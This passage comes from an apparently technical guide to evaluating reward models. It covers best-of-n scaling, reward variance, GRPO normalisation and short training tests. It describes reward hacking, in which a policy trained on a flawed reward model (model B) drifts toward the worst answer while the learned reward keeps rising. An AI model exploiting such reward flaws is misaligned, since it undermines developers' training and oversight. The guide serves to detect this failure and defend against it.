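*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this rise and fall as one of four possible patterns. The true reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then rise. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada work out which pattern to expect when every answer is either correct or incorrect. A second draw helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With very many draws, whether more draws help depends only on the extreme high scores.

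If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean ($\mu_c>\mu_w$) but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation ($\sigma_w>\sigma_c$). The turning point $n^\star$ is roughly given by

$$\log n^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this is about 7 draws. With means 2 apart, it is about 3,000.

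### How slowly A and C train

For the weaker policy, the variance of the true reward is $(50^2-1)/12$, or about 208. On the answers this policy usually gives, C's scores are the true rewards divided by 100, so their variance is 10,000 times smaller, about 0.021. The rare answers from the top half add another 0.006. All of A's variance comes from those rare answers.

The variance theorem has a simple version for policies with a separate logit for each answer. With one training prompt and rewards scaled to run from -1 to 1, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to gain $\gamma$ is

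$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{2\,(1-e^{-\gamma/2})}{\sqrt{\text{reward variance}}}$$

A gain of 10 points on the original scale is a $\gamma$ of 0.20. The minimum times are 0.66 for the true reward, 58 for C and about 680 for A, in arbitrary units. Without a KL penalty, C actually takes about 100 times as long as the true reward, because it gives the same updates at a hundredth of the size. A takes far longer than its minimum, because the policy can learn only from answers that each have a probability of one in 50 million.

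C's problem is specific to this policy. Under a policy that gives all 100 answers equally often, C's variance is 1,483, above the true reward's 833.

### An order of work

The example suggests doing the checks in the following order, starting with those that require the fewest resources. Someone who only needs selection can stop after the fourth.

| Step | What to report | What a failure looks like |
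|---|---|---|
| Name the use | The task, the policy, and either $n$ or the training algorithm | A high score on a test of some other task |
| Sample from the policy | The checkpoint, the sampling settings, and the number of prompts and answers | Accuracy drops sharply from benchmark answers to the policy's own |
| Compare within prompts | Pairwise accuracy averaged over prompts, with its standard error | A strong pooled correlation, but accuracy near 50% |
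| Inspect the highest-scoring answers | The best-of-n curve up to the planned $n$, and the share of top answers with serious faults | The curve turns down, or faults are more common at the top than elsewhere |
| Check the variance | Average within-prompt variance on a common scale, next to accuracy | A correct ranking with nearly equal scores for the policy's usual answers |
| Run a short training test | Learned reward and true reward (or blind win rate) at several distances from the starting policy, for each seed | Learned reward rises while true reward falls, or neither moves |

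### The use and the policy

The best choice of reward model also depends on the subject matter. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al.), the reward model with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 overall and 77.6 on maths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, scored 79.5 overall but 89.8 on maths. Gemini was probably the better choice for selecting solutions to maths problems, despite its lower average.

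The policy matters even for selection. The weaker policy gives the worst answer once in 50 draws instead of once in 100, so best-of-16 with model B picks it 28% of the time instead of 15%.

Accuracy can also vary widely between sets of answers. Suppose C's scores contain a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is tiny on a scale from 0 to 99. C still orders 90% of all pairs correctly, but only 59% of the pairs from the bottom half, where its scores are close together. A benchmark that covers all 100 answers would not show that C is barely better than chance on the weaker policy's answers.

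### Comparing within prompts, and when to pool

Within-prompt accuracy is the safer default because the true rewards may not have meaningful spacing. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that if people only ever compare answers, there may be no true numerical reward beyond the order. On that view, A is faultless and its correlation of 0.19 only reflects the choice of units. (In tasks with many steps, where spacing does matter, the evaluator can use EPIC, DARD or STARC if a true reward is available.)

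An evaluator comparing several reward models can save labels by choosing pairs on which the models disagree. A and B disagree on only 2% of pairs, so finding one that separates them would take about 50 labels if pairs were chosen at random. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) picks the pairs on which two models differ most and sends only those for labelling. This quickly shows which model is better, but a model's accuracy on these pairs doesn't estimate its accuracy in general. The method also misses any mistake that both models make.

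Pooling the answers is right when the reward model will select training data across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this kind of selection on 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, where each answer had a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. The 30% of answers that each of six public reward models scored highest had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

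They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 for the three models trained on pairwise preferences. Training on comparisons doesn't determine the prompt constants, but in these models the constants still contained information about which prompts had good answers.

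The same paper trained reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models trained without it were slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers they selected had ratings 0.12 points lower. So for data selection, the evaluator should report the average quality of the selected set as well as within-prompt accuracy. A higher average isn't always what a developer wants, though, because selecting by uncentred scores favours prompts on which most answers are already good, and the developer may need examples for hard prompts.

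### The highest-scoring answers

Some ranking mistakes are more dangerous than others. A mirror image of model B ranks every answer correctly except the best one, which it puts last. It has the same correlation (0.94) and accuracy (98%) as model B, but best-of-128 yields a true reward of 97.6 with this model and 27.2 with model B.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in reward models that only label answers good or bad. If the model sometimes labels bad answers good, drawing more answers can't raise the accuracy of best-of-n above a fixed ceiling. If its only fault is labeling half of the good answers bad, drawing twice as many answers makes up for it.

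The strict test of the top choice, which *RMGAP* also uses, would give B and its harmless mirror image the same score, zero, on the full list of 100 answers. It therefore helps to read the top answer and see how bad it is.

This takes little human effort. Drawing about 300 answers gives a 95% chance of including one that the policy produces 1% of the time. If the reward model overrates that answer as badly as B does, the answer will be at the top of the list, so a person may need to read only that one. If they read in random order, they might have to read nearly all 300.

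The scores alone can't replace this reading. Yano and colleagues propose estimating $n^\star$ without labels, so that they can stop drawing answers before extra ones do harm. They fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. But B's scores run evenly from 1 to 100, exactly like those of a perfect reward model that adds 1 to every true reward, so no method that uses only the scores could tell the two models apart.

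### Variance and normalised updates

An evaluator can measure variance as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* does, by drawing ten answers to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy and putting every reward model's scores on a common scale. A sample of this size would almost certainly miss the weaker policy's rare good answers. The evaluator would measure 0.021 for C and zero for A, and these values fairly reflect what the policy can learn from at the start.

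Whether low variance matters depends on the training algorithm. For each group of answers to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO and a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO leave out the division, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. With the division, C gives the same updates as the true reward for any group of answers from the bottom half, so its low variance does no harm. A's rescaled scores for those answers are below $10^{-48}$, so a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers would round them to zero before GRPO could divide them.

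Division helps C only if its scores are precise. With the random error of 0.5, noise makes up 92% of the variance in C's scores for the weaker policy's usual answers, and GRPO enlarges the noise along with the signal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved training when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's estimated update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces this error.

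Editing the formatting of answers is also a useful check here. If these harmless edits change the scores about as much as real differences between answers do, normalising the updates won't fix the reward model.

### A short training test

Frick and colleagues point out that a full training run is too expensive for routine evaluation, but a small one is worth doing when the reward model will be used to train a policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues) also found that benchmark scores only weakly predict how well the trained policy performs.

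Model B would look like a good choice in a test that stopped at a KL divergence of 0.1, but further training can leave the policy worse than it started. B's variance for the weaker policy is higher than the true reward's, and its correlation with the true reward on answers 0 to 49 is 0.63, so training starts fast and in the right direction. If the policy follows the exponential tilt, its average true reward rises from 24.5 to 26.6 at a divergence of about 0.1, returns to 24.5 at about 0.5, and then falls towards 0 as the policy learns to give the worst answer every time. The learned reward rises throughout, even while the true reward falls.

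The test can save money by using fewer prompts, but it should move the policy as far from its starting point as the real run will. Best-of-$n$ with a large $n$ can preview this without any training, since it reaches a KL divergence of up to $\log n-(n-1)/n$. For 128 draws that is 3.9, far beyond the point where B starts to do harm. With the weaker policy, best-of-128 on B's scores picks the worst answer 92% of the time.

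This preview can't detect the problem with A and C, since best-of-n works well with both. In a training run with RLOO, the learned and true rewards would both stay almost flat. New preference labels wouldn't help if the ranking is already correct. The developer could try GRPO with C, or first train the policy on better examples so that it produces some answers in the top half.
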